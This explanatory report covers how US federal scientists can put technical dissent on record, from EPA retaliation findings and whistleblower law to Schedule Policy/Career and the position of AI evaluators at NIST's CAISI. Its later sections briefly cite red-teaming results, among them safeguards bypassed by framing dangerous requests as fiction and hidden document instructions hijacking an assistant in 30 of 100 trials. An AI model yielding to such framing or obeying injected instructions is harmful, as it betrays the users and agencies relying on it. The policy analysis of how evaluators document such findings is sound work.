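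The scientists said they received poor performance reviews and were transferred out of the program because they had objected. The EPA's rules should have prevented this. Its 2012 policy extended whistleblower protections to employees who express a differing scientific opinion, and under its 2020 document, retaliation or the threat of it could lead to discipline.

In reports released in September 2024, more than three years after the scientists Martin Phillips, Sarah Gallagher and William Irwin went public, the EPA's inspector general concluded that some of the treatment they had received was retaliation. The inspector general left corrective action to the agency.

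The EPA replied that the events had begun under the previous administration, when political leaders put intense pressure on managers and scientists to approve chemicals faster. It also planned to train managers on whistleblower law and scientific integrity. In October 2021, long before the findings, the agency had announced better record-keeping and a new internal advisory committee for scientific questions about new chemicals.

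Pressure from above may explain why managers wanted shorter lists of hazards, but it does not excuse them for punishing people who objected. The committee and the record-keeping addressed the scientists' main complaint, that hazards disappeared from documents, more directly than the training did.

The findings on retaliation also did not settle the scientific disputes. The inspector general examined why managers had treated the three scientists as they did, and a manager can retaliate against someone whose objection is mistaken. A scientist who wants an assessment corrected still needs someone to review it.

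The White House praised the EPA's staged approach in 2022, and that praise may be deserved for ordinary disagreements, which leave few records when they are resolved well. EPA asks its deputy officials to submit a short summary of each differing opinion, including its subject and resolution, but participants in informal discussions need not report them. The new chemicals program is still a serious counterexample because it tested the approach where managers had a strong interest in the answer.

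### Why the two disputes went differently

Two prominent cases are not enough to show how these procedures usually perform, and the cases differ in more than the agencies' rules. Unger ran an office and had years of experience with senior management, while the EPA scientists were assessors challenging the people who rated their work. A junior FDA reviewer might have found it much harder to appeal against Woodcock. Still, some of the differences come from how the two agencies handle disagreement.

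FDA and EPA differ in who controls the text of a scientific review. FDA reviewers write and sign their own reviews, and a superior who disagrees adds a separate memorandum explaining why. Woodcock could overrule Unger without changing his review. An EPA team produces a joint assessment, so whoever controls the final draft can remove the mention of a hazard, and readers may never learn that it was there. The same would be true of the battery report if the dissenting scientist had recorded the objection only in the margins of a draft. Separate signed reviews take more time, but they keep each reviewer's findings on record even when nobody files a formal dissent.

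The reviewers' independence from the dispute also mattered. The FDA's appeal went to a board without members from the drug center, and the board was willing to criticize one of the agency's most powerful officials. The EPA's approach depends heavily on the manager responsible for the product, who may also be responsible for the deadline. If that manager has taken a side, the EPA suggests turning to another manager or a deputy integrity official, but neither has to make a finding.

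A fixed timetable also helped. Unger got an answer before the drug went on sale, when his appeal could still have changed the decision. The inspector general's reports came long after the reviews in question. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a retaliation investigation requires evidence about motives and takes longer than a review of a scientific file. That delay is a good reason for agencies to resolve the technical question quickly and separately, rather than in a retaliation case.

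Neither the FDA nor the EPA had an independent reviewer who could overturn its scientific conclusions. The FDA's board was independent but could formally examine only the process. The EPA's peer reviewers could have judged the science, but managers decided whether to consult them. The NRC's panel comes closest because it examines the technical question itself, though its report is only advisory.

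### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's Dissent Channel accepts disagreements about policy, which the EPA turns away. The department created the channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could object to foreign policy without going through their superiors. The department's Foreign Affairs Manual forbids reprisals and assigns each message to the Policy Planning Staff, which advises the Secretary of State. The staff passes the message to senior leaders and normally has 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply.

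No panel determines who is right, because a policy disagreement often has no answer that experts could verify. The dissenter is asking the people in charge to weigh the country's interests differently, so the number of supporters is also relevant. In 2017, about 1,000 diplomats and other staff signed a message against President Trump's order restricting travel from seven mainly Muslim countries, which showed the department's leaders how widespread the objection was. In a factual dispute like the one over the battery report, the number of signatures would have no bearing on whether the shipping damage was real.

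Politicians also respond differently to policy dissent. The White House press secretary said the 2017 signers should "get with the program or they can go". Elected officials can fairly expect staff to carry out a lawful policy once the staff's objections have been heard, but they can't fairly expect a scientist to change an estimate of a failure rate to suit them.

The State Department's Dissent Channel is meant to be confidential, whereas the FDA published its internal dispute over the drug eteplirsen. In July 2021, diplomats in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse. When a House committee demanded the message, Secretary of State Antony Blinken resisted, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissent. In 2023 he let members read a redacted copy. His argument is stronger for diplomats' candid advice than for a technical review, which other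 experts need to see to check it.

Many objections combine the two kinds of disagreement, and the NRC accepts both in one filing. If the EPA's rules applied at the Census Bureau, a statistician who thought a privacy method both failed technically and sacrificed too much detail would have to separate the two complaints and would have no way to file the second.

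## Legal protection for officials who put technical dissent on record

Managers in the EPA's new chemicals program retaliated against scientists who expressed differing opinions, although the agency had promised to protect them. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 lets employees take reprisal cases to a board outside their agency, which can reverse a dismissal or transfer and award back pay. But the act protects people who report serious wrongdoing or danger, and a scientist who merely thinks a number is wrong usually isn't reporting either.

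### What the act protects

The main protection is section 2302(b)(8) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, which bars officials with authority over personnel from punishing an employee, or threatening to, because of a protected disclosure. Punishment can mean a dismissal, a transfer, a poor performance review or a significant change in duties, so giving a scientist much duller work could qualify.

A disclosure is protected if the employee reasonably believes that it is evidence of at least one of the following:

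| Category | How the board and the courts read it | Battery example |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of a law, rule or regulation | Any violation | The agency skipped a test that a regulation requires |
| Gross mismanagement | A decision that seriously threatens the agency's mission | Managers abolished all checks on test data |
| Gross waste of funds | Spending far out of proportion to the benefit | The agency bought a costly test chamber it had no use for |
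| Abuse of authority | Arbitrary use of power that harms someone's rights or benefits a favored party | The director cut the number of failures to please the manufacturer |
| Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Serious harm that is likely and reasonably close | Batteries already on sale are likely to start fires |

The employee can be wrong, as long as a disinterested observer who knew what the employee knew or could easily have found out could reasonably reach the same conclusion. The battery scientist would keep the protection even if later tests proved that shipping had damaged the four units, but might lose it by ignoring shipping records in the next office.

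A vague worry about safety does not count as a substantial and specific danger. *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) concerned a police chief who told a newspaper that her force was too small. The Federal Circuit considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be.

The act also excludes most disagreements over policy. A communication about a lawful, discretionary policy decision is not a disclosure unless the employee reasonably believes that it is evidence of one of the five categories. The Federal Circuit had ruled similarly in *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), holding that criticism of a lawful policy counts as a report of gross mismanagement only if reasonable people could not debate the agency's error. Technical dissent rarely meets that test because the alleged error is nearly always debatable.

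The form of the disclosure matters much less. A memo to a supervisor counts, even if the supervisor took part in the wrongdoing. So does a report that an employee makes as part of the job. According to *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act* (2019), a summary by the law firm Zuckerman Law, the 2012 amendments protect such reports if the employee proves that the agency acted in reprisal. Congress later limited that extra burden to employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing, so it would not apply to someone who tests batteries.

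### The same memo, written twice

Suppose the battery report is out, and the scientist sends a supervisor this memo:

> The report should count all six failures. The evidence that shipping damaged four of the units is weak. I would put the failure rate at 3 percent, not 1 percent.

This dissent is a difference over method, since the report disclosed the exclusion and competent people could disagree about the damage. A manager who transferred the scientist for writing the dissent might break agency policy but would probably not violate section 2302(b)(8).

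The scientist could instead have written:

> The report leaves out four units that overheated while charging. I examined them and found no sign of shipping damage. This model is on sale, and people charge it indoors. If I am right, up to 3 in 100 units could overheat, and someone could be hurt this winter. We should warn buyers.

The act would probably cover the second memo because it identifies a serious harm, a reason to think it likely and a time when it could happen. The agency might argue that laboratory tests are harsher than ordinary use, but a disinterested observer could still reasonably side with the scientist.

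Both memos rest on the same six failures. A scientist who fears a fire should therefore say so and explain why. Adding an alarming paragraph does not protect a scientist who has no such fear, because the belief must be genuine as well as reasonable. The law still gives dissenters an incentive to present a modest disagreement as an emergency, which makes the disagreement harder for colleagues to discuss calmly. It also offers little protection to people whose work is far removed from physical danger, such as a statistician who disputes a method of adjusting survey data.

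Section 2302(b)(9) may also help the employee who wrote the first memo. It protects employees who lawfully give information to an inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) or another office responsible for internal investigation or review, even if the information doesn't show wrongdoing. A scientific integrity office might qualify, but it's less clear that an NRC panel reviewing a DPO would.

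### Censorship of research

Congress addressed scientists directly in section 110 of the *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012*, which protects employees who disclose evidence of censorship, defined as any effort to distort, misrepresent or suppress research, analysis or technical information. Cause of Action's *From MSPB Watch, an insight into the WPEA* reproduces part of the Senate committee's report, in which the committee said it had heard of employees facing discouragement or retaliation for disclosing censorship.

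Section 110 protects an employee who discloses censorship only if the employee also reasonably believes that the censorship is causing, or will cause, one of the five kinds of wrongdoing or danger in the main test. The committee acknowledged that existing law might already cover some of these disclosures, so the amendment mostly removed doubt.

Abuse of authority is the clearest link. If the director reduced the failure count from six to two because the manufacturer complained, the scientist can report that an official suppressed data to benefit a favored company, without having to show that anyone will be hurt. The scientist probably has no censorship to report if the director sincerely accepted a poor argument about shipping damage.

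Dissent may also be protected if it reports a breach of a rule. The board has accepted some written agency policies as rules, so violating a scientific integrity policy might count. The policy's wording would then matter in a whistleblower case. A NIST scientist could point to a specific ban on interference in the 2024 order, if it is still in force, but the Commerce Department's 2026 order contains no such ban.

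### From complaint to court

OSC investigates reprisals and can prosecute them before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which acts as a court for federal employment disputes. A typical case works like this:

1. The employee files a complaint with OSC, which has 240 days to decide whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that reprisal took place.
2. OSC can negotiate with the agency, ask the board to suspend the personnel action (initially for 45 days), or petition the board to order a remedy.
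3. If OSC closes the case, the employee has 60 days to go to the board alone. The employee can also do so if OSC has not agreed to seek a remedy within 120 days.
4. An administrative judge hears the case and issues an initial decision, which either side can ask the board's members to review.
5. An employee who loses can appeal to the Federal Circuit or another federal appeals court.

Employees with full appeal rights can take a dismissal straight to the board and argue there that it was a reprisal.

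An employee must first establish that the disclosure was protected, and many scientific dissenters would lose at this step. After that, the burden of proof favors the employee, who has to show only that the disclosure contributed to the personnel action, for example by showing that the manager knew about it and acted soon afterwards. The agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

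Under the U.S. Code, OSC has a separate role reviewing disclosures of wrongdoing and forwarding them to agency heads where appropriate, which could get a scientist an answer on the substance. If OSC finds a substantial likelihood that the disclosure is correct, the agency must investigate itself and report its findings in writing, normally within 60 days. OSC then sends the report to the president and Congress, along with any comments from the employee.

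Neither OSC nor the board appears to count cases about scientific dissent separately, so it is unclear how often such cases succeed. Cases can also take much longer than the time limits suggest. The board needs two members to decide appeals, and it had fewer than two between January 2017 and March 2022. Administrative judges kept working, but a backlog of nearly 3,800 cases built up at the board. An employee who had won before a judge could wait years for the board to resolve the agency's challenge.

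### The enforcement bodies in late 2026

The board lost its quorum again in 2025 and regained it that October, when the Senate confirmed James Woodruff as its second member, according to FedManager's *MSPB Quorum Restored after Confirmation of James Woodruff*. FedManager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies* reports that Woodruff became chairman in August 2026 and that both members are Republicans. President Trump fired the Democratic member, Cathy Harris, in 2025, and the third seat was still vacant in August 2026.

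Trump also fired Hampton Dellinger, the head of the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), and the office had no permanent leader until the Senate confirmed Charles Baldis in August 2026. Baldis had advised the acting head, according to OSC's *Senate Confirms Charles Baldis as Special Counsel of OSC* (2026). The office is still active, and its *Press Releases* include a report to the president on a whistleblower's allegations about a federal disability employment program.

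Both bodies can therefore function, but with less independence than Congress intended. A board member or special counsel who knows why a predecessor lost the job may hesitate to rule against the administration. Some employees have already given up on the board. Liz Oyer, who lost her post as the Justice Department's pardon attorney after refusing to recommend restoring Mel Gibson's gun rights, called it "a dead end" and sued for reinstatement (Wagner, 2026, *Former pardon atty calls MSPB 'a dead end,' sues for reinstatement*).

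The board is also losing cases to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. Wagner's *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (2026) describes four July regulations that move several types of appeal to OPM. According to AFGE, the largest federal employees' union, one of them lets OPM declare current employees unsuitable, order their removal and then hear their appeals. AFGE and three other unions sued in August to overturn that regulation.

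A larger threat comes from the administration's argument that Article II of the Constitution lets the president dismiss career staff despite civil service law. In June 2026 the full Federal Circuit agreed to hear a challenge to such firings, a step that *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (Wagner 2026) describes as reserved for the most important cases. *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner 2026) reports that Jesse Furman, a district judge in New York, rejected the argument in October, writing that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system." It also reports that another judge has since let a fired immigration judge's challenge go ahead. If the administration wins, the statute might no longer guarantee a dismissed scientist a hearing.

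### Who has less protection

The act works best for permanent career employees. Others have fewer rights:

| Group | Protection against reprisal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probationary employees | The same act, through OSC | Usually no ordinary appeal to the board against dismissal |
| Term employees | The same act, through OSC | No right to renewal when the term ends |
| Contractors' employees | A separate law, through an inspector general and then a federal court | No access to OSC or the board |
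| Guest researchers | Depends on who employs and funds them | Possibly no federal protection |
| Schedule Policy/Career employees | A ban that their own agency enforces | No access to OSC or the board |

A probationary scientist can still bring a whistleblower case after going to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), but must prove that a disclosure contributed to the dismissal. Someone fired for an ordinary technical disagreement would have few grounds for a claim. The mass firings of early 2025 showed how vulnerable these employees are. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had unlawfully directed agencies to fire thousands of recent hires, but did not order reinstatement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025). The government appealed, and the appeals court heard the case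 in August 2026.

The law for contractors' employees covers reports of dangers to public health or safety, and of waste, mismanagement, abuse and lawbreaking connected with federal contracts or grants. It also applies to employees of organizations with federal grants, which would include many visiting university researchers. A guest researcher who has no employer, or whose employer has no federal money, may fall outside both laws. Section 110, on censorship, covers only federal employees and applicants. These gaps matter at NIST, where associates outnumber federal staff.

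### Schedule Policy/Career

The newest gap in legal protection affects career employees whose jobs the president considers policy-influencing. Trump created this category as Schedule F in 2020, Biden revoked it, and Trump restored it on the first day of his second term. It is now called Schedule Policy/Career. On June 3, 2026, Trump moved the first employees into it with an order published in the Federal Register, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026).

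The order affects about 8,000 people, far fewer than the 50,000 OPM first estimated. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) counts more than 4,800 positions in the order's appendix, mostly managers but also epidemiologists, health scientists and physicians at the CDC. *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the order also covers the deputy directors who oversee NIH's in-house and external research. At NIST the order lists only four position descriptions, all for policy advisers, so scientists there are not directly affected so far, although Bednar expects the president to add more positions.

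Employees in Schedule Policy/Career cannot appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board or turn to the Office of Special Counsel. Reprisal for whistleblowing is still forbidden, but OPM's *OPM Finalizes Schedule Policy/Career Rule to Strengthen Accountability* confirms that employing agencies will enforce the ban themselves. According to Defense One (2026), complaints go to the agency's general counsel, whose job includes defending the agency.

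The president's order cites survey figures to justify the change, including one showing that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove someone for serious misconduct. That is a problem, and a president can reasonably want senior officials who carry out lawful policy. But the problem is a reason to simplify dismissals, which the government could do while still letting an outside body hear claims of reprisal. A critique in the National Law Review compares the new arrangement to a fox guarding the hen house.

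OPM's legal basis is that the act already excludes positions exempt from the competitive service because of their policy-making character, so OSC loses its authority over a job once the president puts it in that group. The dispute is over whether the exclusion can apply to career staff. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress wrote it for political appointees. The Project On Government Oversight's *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* calls for independent enforcement for the employees affected.

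No court had ruled on that complaint by mid-November 2026, and the rule remains in effect unless a court or Congress intervenes. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* shows that the government moved to dismiss the case in August for lack of jurisdiction and that the plaintiffs had won no relief. The government also opposed the plaintiffs' request to let seven affected members give evidence under pseudonyms. Bednar thinks some of the arguments against the schedule are serious but expects the Supreme Court to be hostile to them.

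### A written dissent as a federal record

A scientist who has no whistleblower claim can still leave a record. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve adequate documentation of their decisions. Under the National Archives' rules, even a draft or working paper is a record if its author circulated it for official purposes and it contains unique information that helps explain what the agency did. The first battery memo would probably qualify, but notes the scientist never shared probably would not.

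An agency may destroy a record only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Agencies commonly keep senior officials' emails permanently and most other employees' for seven years, so an emailed objection might be destroyed while the product it concerns is still in use. The NRC keeps differing professional opinion (DPO) files for 30 years.

Keeping a memo also does not link it to the report it criticizes. Someone looking into the battery report would have to guess that an objection existed and then ask for it, whereas the NRC lists closed DPOs on an internal website.

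Anyone can request the memo under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency can often withhold it under the exemption for internal deliberation. For up to 25 years, this exemption protects opinions and recommendations that precede a decision. The agency must still release any facts it can reasonably separate from them, and since 2016 it can withhold the rest only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would cause harm. A requester might therefore receive the test results for the four units but not the scientist's argument for counting them.

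The Supreme Court applied the exemption to scientific work in *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021). Federal biologists had drafted opinions concluding that a proposed EPA rule on power plant cooling systems would probably jeopardize protected species. The EPA then changed its proposal, and the final opinions found no jeopardy. The Court let the wildlife agencies withhold the drafts because the drafts did not represent the agencies' final view.

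An agency will find it harder to withhold an objection written after the report is published, because the objection can't have contributed to the original decision, although the agency may argue that it is now deliberating about a revision. Scientists have the best chance of changing the report if they object to the draft, but that is also when their objection is least likely to become public.

The scientist could also give the memo to a journalist. The act protects public disclosures that meet its test, unless a statute specifically forbids them or an executive order requires secrecy. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency regulation forbidding a disclosure does not remove the protection. The scientist could still face legal risk if the battery memo contained the manufacturer's trade secrets, which a criminal statute protects. Sending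 it to OSC or an inspector general would be much safer.

Nondisclosure agreements may soon complicate this further. McKenzie reports that in spring 2026 the administration set out plans to make all federal workers sign agreements not to share "confidential" information. Existing law requires such agreements to state that they do not override whistleblower rights. Wagner (2026) reports in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that Virginia Democrats have proposed letting whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplines them for breaking such an agreement. That could help whoever wrote the second battery memo, but a scientist who released the first would probably have no whistleblower rights.

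## Whether AI safety staff at NIST could record technical dissent

Staff who test AI models at NIST can put a technical disagreement in writing, but no NIST rule requires anyone to respond. They have more recourse if a superior removes a finding for a non-scientific reason, because NIST has a complaint procedure for that. If they accept the findings but object to the policy based on them, they have little recourse inside the agency. Other NIST scientists face the same gaps, but CAISI's staff are more vulnerable than most because their center is very small, has no permanent director and handles data that companies want to keep secret.

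### CAISI in late 2026

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reformed it in June 2025 and called the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In 2026 it changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". NIST's notices still often use "CAISI".

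The center's mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes these tasks:

- make voluntary agreements with AI companies, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons
- compare American and foreign systems, and look for backdoors in systems from adversaries
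- develop guidelines on security and help industry write voluntary standards
- work on evaluations with other agencies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies"

The last task is a policy goal, and it blurs the line between technical remarks and comments on policy. If an evaluator tells a conference that a test required by a foreign regulator works well, the remark is technical, but it may also undercut the center's official position.

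CAISI's leadership has changed often. One director started in April and lost the job within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as head of the agency earlier that month, and he still held both jobs in November.

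The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The $10 million would cover 40 people at $250,000 each for pay, benefits and overhead, if the center bought no computing time. NIST does not appear to publish how many people work there or on what kinds of appointment. The kind of appointment matters because probationary staff, term employees and NIST associates all have weaker protection than permanent employees.

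Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, and both groups could be right.

The center's access to models depends on companies' goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let it test new models before and after release. In May 2026 the trade newspaper DIGITIMES reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also give the government access to unreleased models.

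The public now sees fewer results from this testing. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, cited a Wall Street Journal story that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The center has continued to publish some research, although the Associated Press wrote that it "has stopped publishing its research". The halt apparently does not cover Chinese models, since NIST's list of releases includes assessments of two of them, published in June and August 2026. The list also includes guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027.

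### How NIST clears a report

Most technical disagreements would come up while NIST reviews a draft. Traditionally, a manuscript went to colleagues with the right expertise, then to the author's managers, and then to an editorial board at one of NIST's two main campuses. When NIST contributed to the Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025), it had recently streamlined many of these reviews, but the new steps do not appear to be public. NIST planned to survey staff once the new policy had been in place for a year, and to use its publication database to find where drafts are delayed.

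Technical review gives a dissenter some leverage, because a reviewer can ask why the team chose one method over another before the report is published. It helps less when the dissenter is a team member who is not a reviewer. That person can comment on the draft or decline to be an author, but readers cannot tell from a missing name that someone disagreed.

CAISI's reports may not always go through this review. The clearance rules are in an order on "fundamental research communications", a term that in federal usage normally covers work whose results researchers usually publish and share. A confidential test of an unreleased model fits that description poorly. If CAISI sends its results only to the company and the White House, it may be able to skip the step at which an evaluator could object.

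Several other protections also depend on publication, so they help an evaluator much less if the report was never going to be public. NIST's 2024 scientific integrity order, if it is still in force, forbids censorship and unreasonable delay in clearing drafts. The Department of Commerce's 2026 order requires bureaus to correct honest errors in scientific information and to notify the relevant audiences.

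NIST's limits on policy comment apply at the same stage, so a report must keep to its scientific or technical findings unless authorized to go further. Staff may still give personal views, including on social media, if they include a suitable disclaimer and don't use NIST's logo or an official email address, but this does not allow them to disclose confidential test results.

### Three invented cases

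| Case | Best route | What to file | Who decides | What stays on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report understates a dangerous capability | Technical review of the draft | A dated comment with the alternative analysis | The lead author and the managers who clear the report | The comment, usually apart from the published report |
| A superior removes or delays a finding | Scientific integrity complaint | A written allegation with dated drafts | A senior NIST scientist, or officials outside NIST if the superior is in the Director's Office | A confidential case file and perhaps an anonymous summary |
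| The findings are right but the policy is reckless | None inside NIST | A memo to a supervisor | Nobody has to | The memo |

**An understated capability.** Suppose CAISI gives a new model 50 tasks that each involve breaking into a practice computer network. The team allows one attempt per task, and the model succeeds at nine. The draft report gives a success rate of 18 percent and calls the risk modest. An evaluator repeats the test with ten attempts per task, and the model succeeds at least once on 21 tasks, or 42 percent.

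Both numbers are valid. The lower one estimates how often a single attempt works, and the higher one estimates how many of the tasks an attacker could complete given ten attempts at each. The evaluator thinks the higher number matters more because extra attempts take an attacker very little effort. Colleagues reply that a real company would notice nine failed break-ins and lock the attacker out.

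The evaluator should raise this in writing during the review and attach the results. According to one of NIST's own documents, AI evaluations are statistically sounder when evaluators explicitly adopt a model for analyzing the results. The evaluator could cite this to insist that the report at least explain which quantity the 18 percent measures. The lead author and the managers can still publish the lower figure alone.

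A complaint to the scientific integrity officer would probably fail because nobody fabricated or hid anything, and the officer has already dismissed one allegation as a difference of scientific opinion. The Commerce Department's rule on correcting errors would help if the team had miscounted, but not here, because 18 percent is the right answer to a narrower question.

Once the report is public, the Information Quality Act provides another way to challenge it. Under the guidelines that implement the Act, people affected by information an agency has released can request a correction, and agencies generally post the requests and their replies online. An outside security company might therefore get a written public answer about the 18 percent figure. The evaluator who ran the test might not count as an affected person, and so could have a weaker claim to an answer than the company.

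In another draft, the team reports that a model's safeguards failed in 40 of 50 attempts when testers presented dangerous requests as fiction. A week before the report is due, a superior deletes the paragraph.

Whether the superior may delete the paragraph depends on the reason. The superior may worry that it would teach readers the trick. NIST's 2024 order allows for this concern, since it ties the release of information to privacy, classification and "responsible communication of scientific information". The center's evaluations are supposed to be unclassified, so secrecy rules alone should rarely justify a deletion, but "responsible communication" can cover almost any worry about misuse. Publishing the failure rate without the method would be a reasonable compromise. If the superior deleted the paragraph because the company objected, that is interference, and the evaluator has grounds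 for a complaint.

The evaluator should first ask for the reason in writing, though a careful superior may decline to write it down. In February 2026, Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) reported that NIST was limiting many international researchers to three years at the agency, and that only high-level leaders had received written notice. NIST said it had not finalized the change, but sources inside the agency said it was already in effect. One scientist said, "If it's written down, then people can point to it." If the superior gives only a spoken explanation, the evaluator can email them a summary the same day and ask whether it is accurate.

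CAISI's acting director also runs NIST, so NIST would have to refer a complaint about him to the Commerce Department or another outside body, and the complaint could reach the inspector general. Outside review is slower than review within NIST but more independent, and that independence is an accidental benefit of leaving the center without its own director.

If the instruction came from the White House, the complaint procedures would cover only the people at NIST or the department who carried it out, because neither agency's order applies to White House staff. The informal reporting arrangement that the Associated Press described therefore leaves the people most likely to want a politically convenient result outside the complaint process.

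A delay is harder to contest than a deletion because it is easy to explain. NIST's order forbids "unreasonable" delay but does not define it in days, and both complaints about delayed approvals in fiscal year 2024 ended without a finding of undue influence. AI reports go out of date quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and GLM-5.3 on August 14, 59 days later. NIST's own time limits for complaints are not public, but the Commerce Department's add up to 171 days. At Z.ai's pace, a company might replace its model twice before a committee agreed that a report should have been released.

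CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI for USAi, a government platform. Suppose CAISI correctly reports that hidden instructions in a document took over an AI assistant in 30 of 100 trials, and GSA offers the assistant to agencies anyway. A CAISI staff member accepts the figure but thinks GSA's decision is reckless.

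GSA may have a defensible reason, for instance that it intends agencies to use the assistant only on documents they wrote themselves. The staff member has no way to make GSA explain its reason. The NRC's procedure for differing professional opinions covers policy positions, and the State Department's Dissent Channel exists for them, but NIST has neither. A memo to a supervisor would put the objection on record, but the people who made the decision might never read it.

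Staff can often restate part of such an objection as a finding. If attackers planted instructions in ten documents that an agency gave to the assistant, they could expect about three takeovers at the rate CAISI measured. The staff member could propose adding that calculation to the report, since it stays within the technical findings and would show GSA what the 30 percent means in practice. The staff member would need approval to add that three takeovers are too many.

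A federal statute protects employees' right to give information to Congress. Congress may be the most useful outlet for a policy objection because, unlike NIST, it can question GSA. The staff member would still need advice before sharing a company's confidential data. If the decision broke a law or created a specific danger to the public, whistleblower law would also apply.

### An agency without licenses

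The NRC's procedure seems at first to be a poor model for CAISI, because CAISI doesn't issue licenses. A nuclear engineer who successfully challenges the basis for a license can change what a company may do, while a CAISI evaluator who won an argument would usually change only a sentence or a number.

The NRC requires only that a position appear in a signed and dated official record, not that it have legal force. A finished CAISI assessment could easily meet that standard. Slides for a White House briefing or an informal message telling a company that its model seemed safe enough might not. Non-concurrence, the NRC's procedure for draft documents, fits CAISI better because it requires only a document and someone who has to sign it.

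A standard is harder to contest when staff or outsiders cannot see it. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not published the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group. An evaluator who thought the framework set the bar for a dangerous capability too high could not discuss the text openly with outside experts.

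Confidential data is less of an obstacle to recording dissent than to publishing it. CAISI could follow the NRC and restrict access to sensitive case files while still listing the cases internally. CAISI has signed a cooperative research and development agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. When a federal laboratory works with a company under this kind of agreement, the law bars the laboratory from disclosing the company's trade secrets and lets it withhold some of the resulting data for up to five years. An evaluator's dissent might therefore remain secret until long after the model was obsolete, but it would be on record, and an inspector general could read it.

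Disputes about classified work would be harder to review. CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified, but it also works with intelligence agencies. Only people with the right clearance could review a dispute about that work, and at a small center, most of them might already have taken part in it.

### What NIST staff have done in practice

NIST's AI staff have had serious disagreements with their leaders, but none is publicly known to have filed a formal scientific integrity complaint about an AI finding.

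The earliest prominent dispute was over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the AI Safety Institute. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. In March 2024 Sharon Goldman reported in VentureBeat that NIST staff were threatening to resign over the appointment. According to her anonymous sources, staff worried that his links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people focus on catastrophic risks from AI, would compromise the institute's objectivity. They also complained that the hiring process was rushed. The Commerce Department named him head of AI safety the following month.

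A dissent procedure for technical findings would not have covered the staff's objection to hiring Christiano, since they were not disputing a result. They might have had a scientific integrity complaint, because NIST's 2024 order, issued that same month, requires the agency to choose scientists on their merits. But the complaint would have been weak, because Christiano was a well-known researcher in the field. Nobody seems to have filed one, since none of the concerns that NIST's integrity officer listed for that fiscal year was about hiring.

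The unpublished red-teaming report is much closer to the case of the deleted finding. In October 2024, at a conference in Virginia, a few dozen researchers attacked several AI systems to find their weaknesses, in an exercise organized with a NIST program. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, as well as shortcomings in NIST's own guidance for testing AI. NIST never published the report on the exercise. Will Knight, who described these events in *Wired* in August 2025, cited anonymous sources who said the report was one of several AI documents NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

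If that account is right, the decision was politically motivated even though nobody in the new administration had asked for it. NIST's 2024 order, then in force, defined interference "motivated by political considerations" as political interference, so a member of the team could have filed a complaint. The order's definition of inappropriate influence is missing an "or", which would have made it harder to rely on than a separate sentence that forbids suppressing findings for political purposes.

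No complaint about the red-teaming report is known. The two complaints about delayed approvals cannot have concerned it, because they date from a fiscal year that ended before the exercise. NIST has apparently not published figures for the following year, so a complaint could have gone unnoticed.

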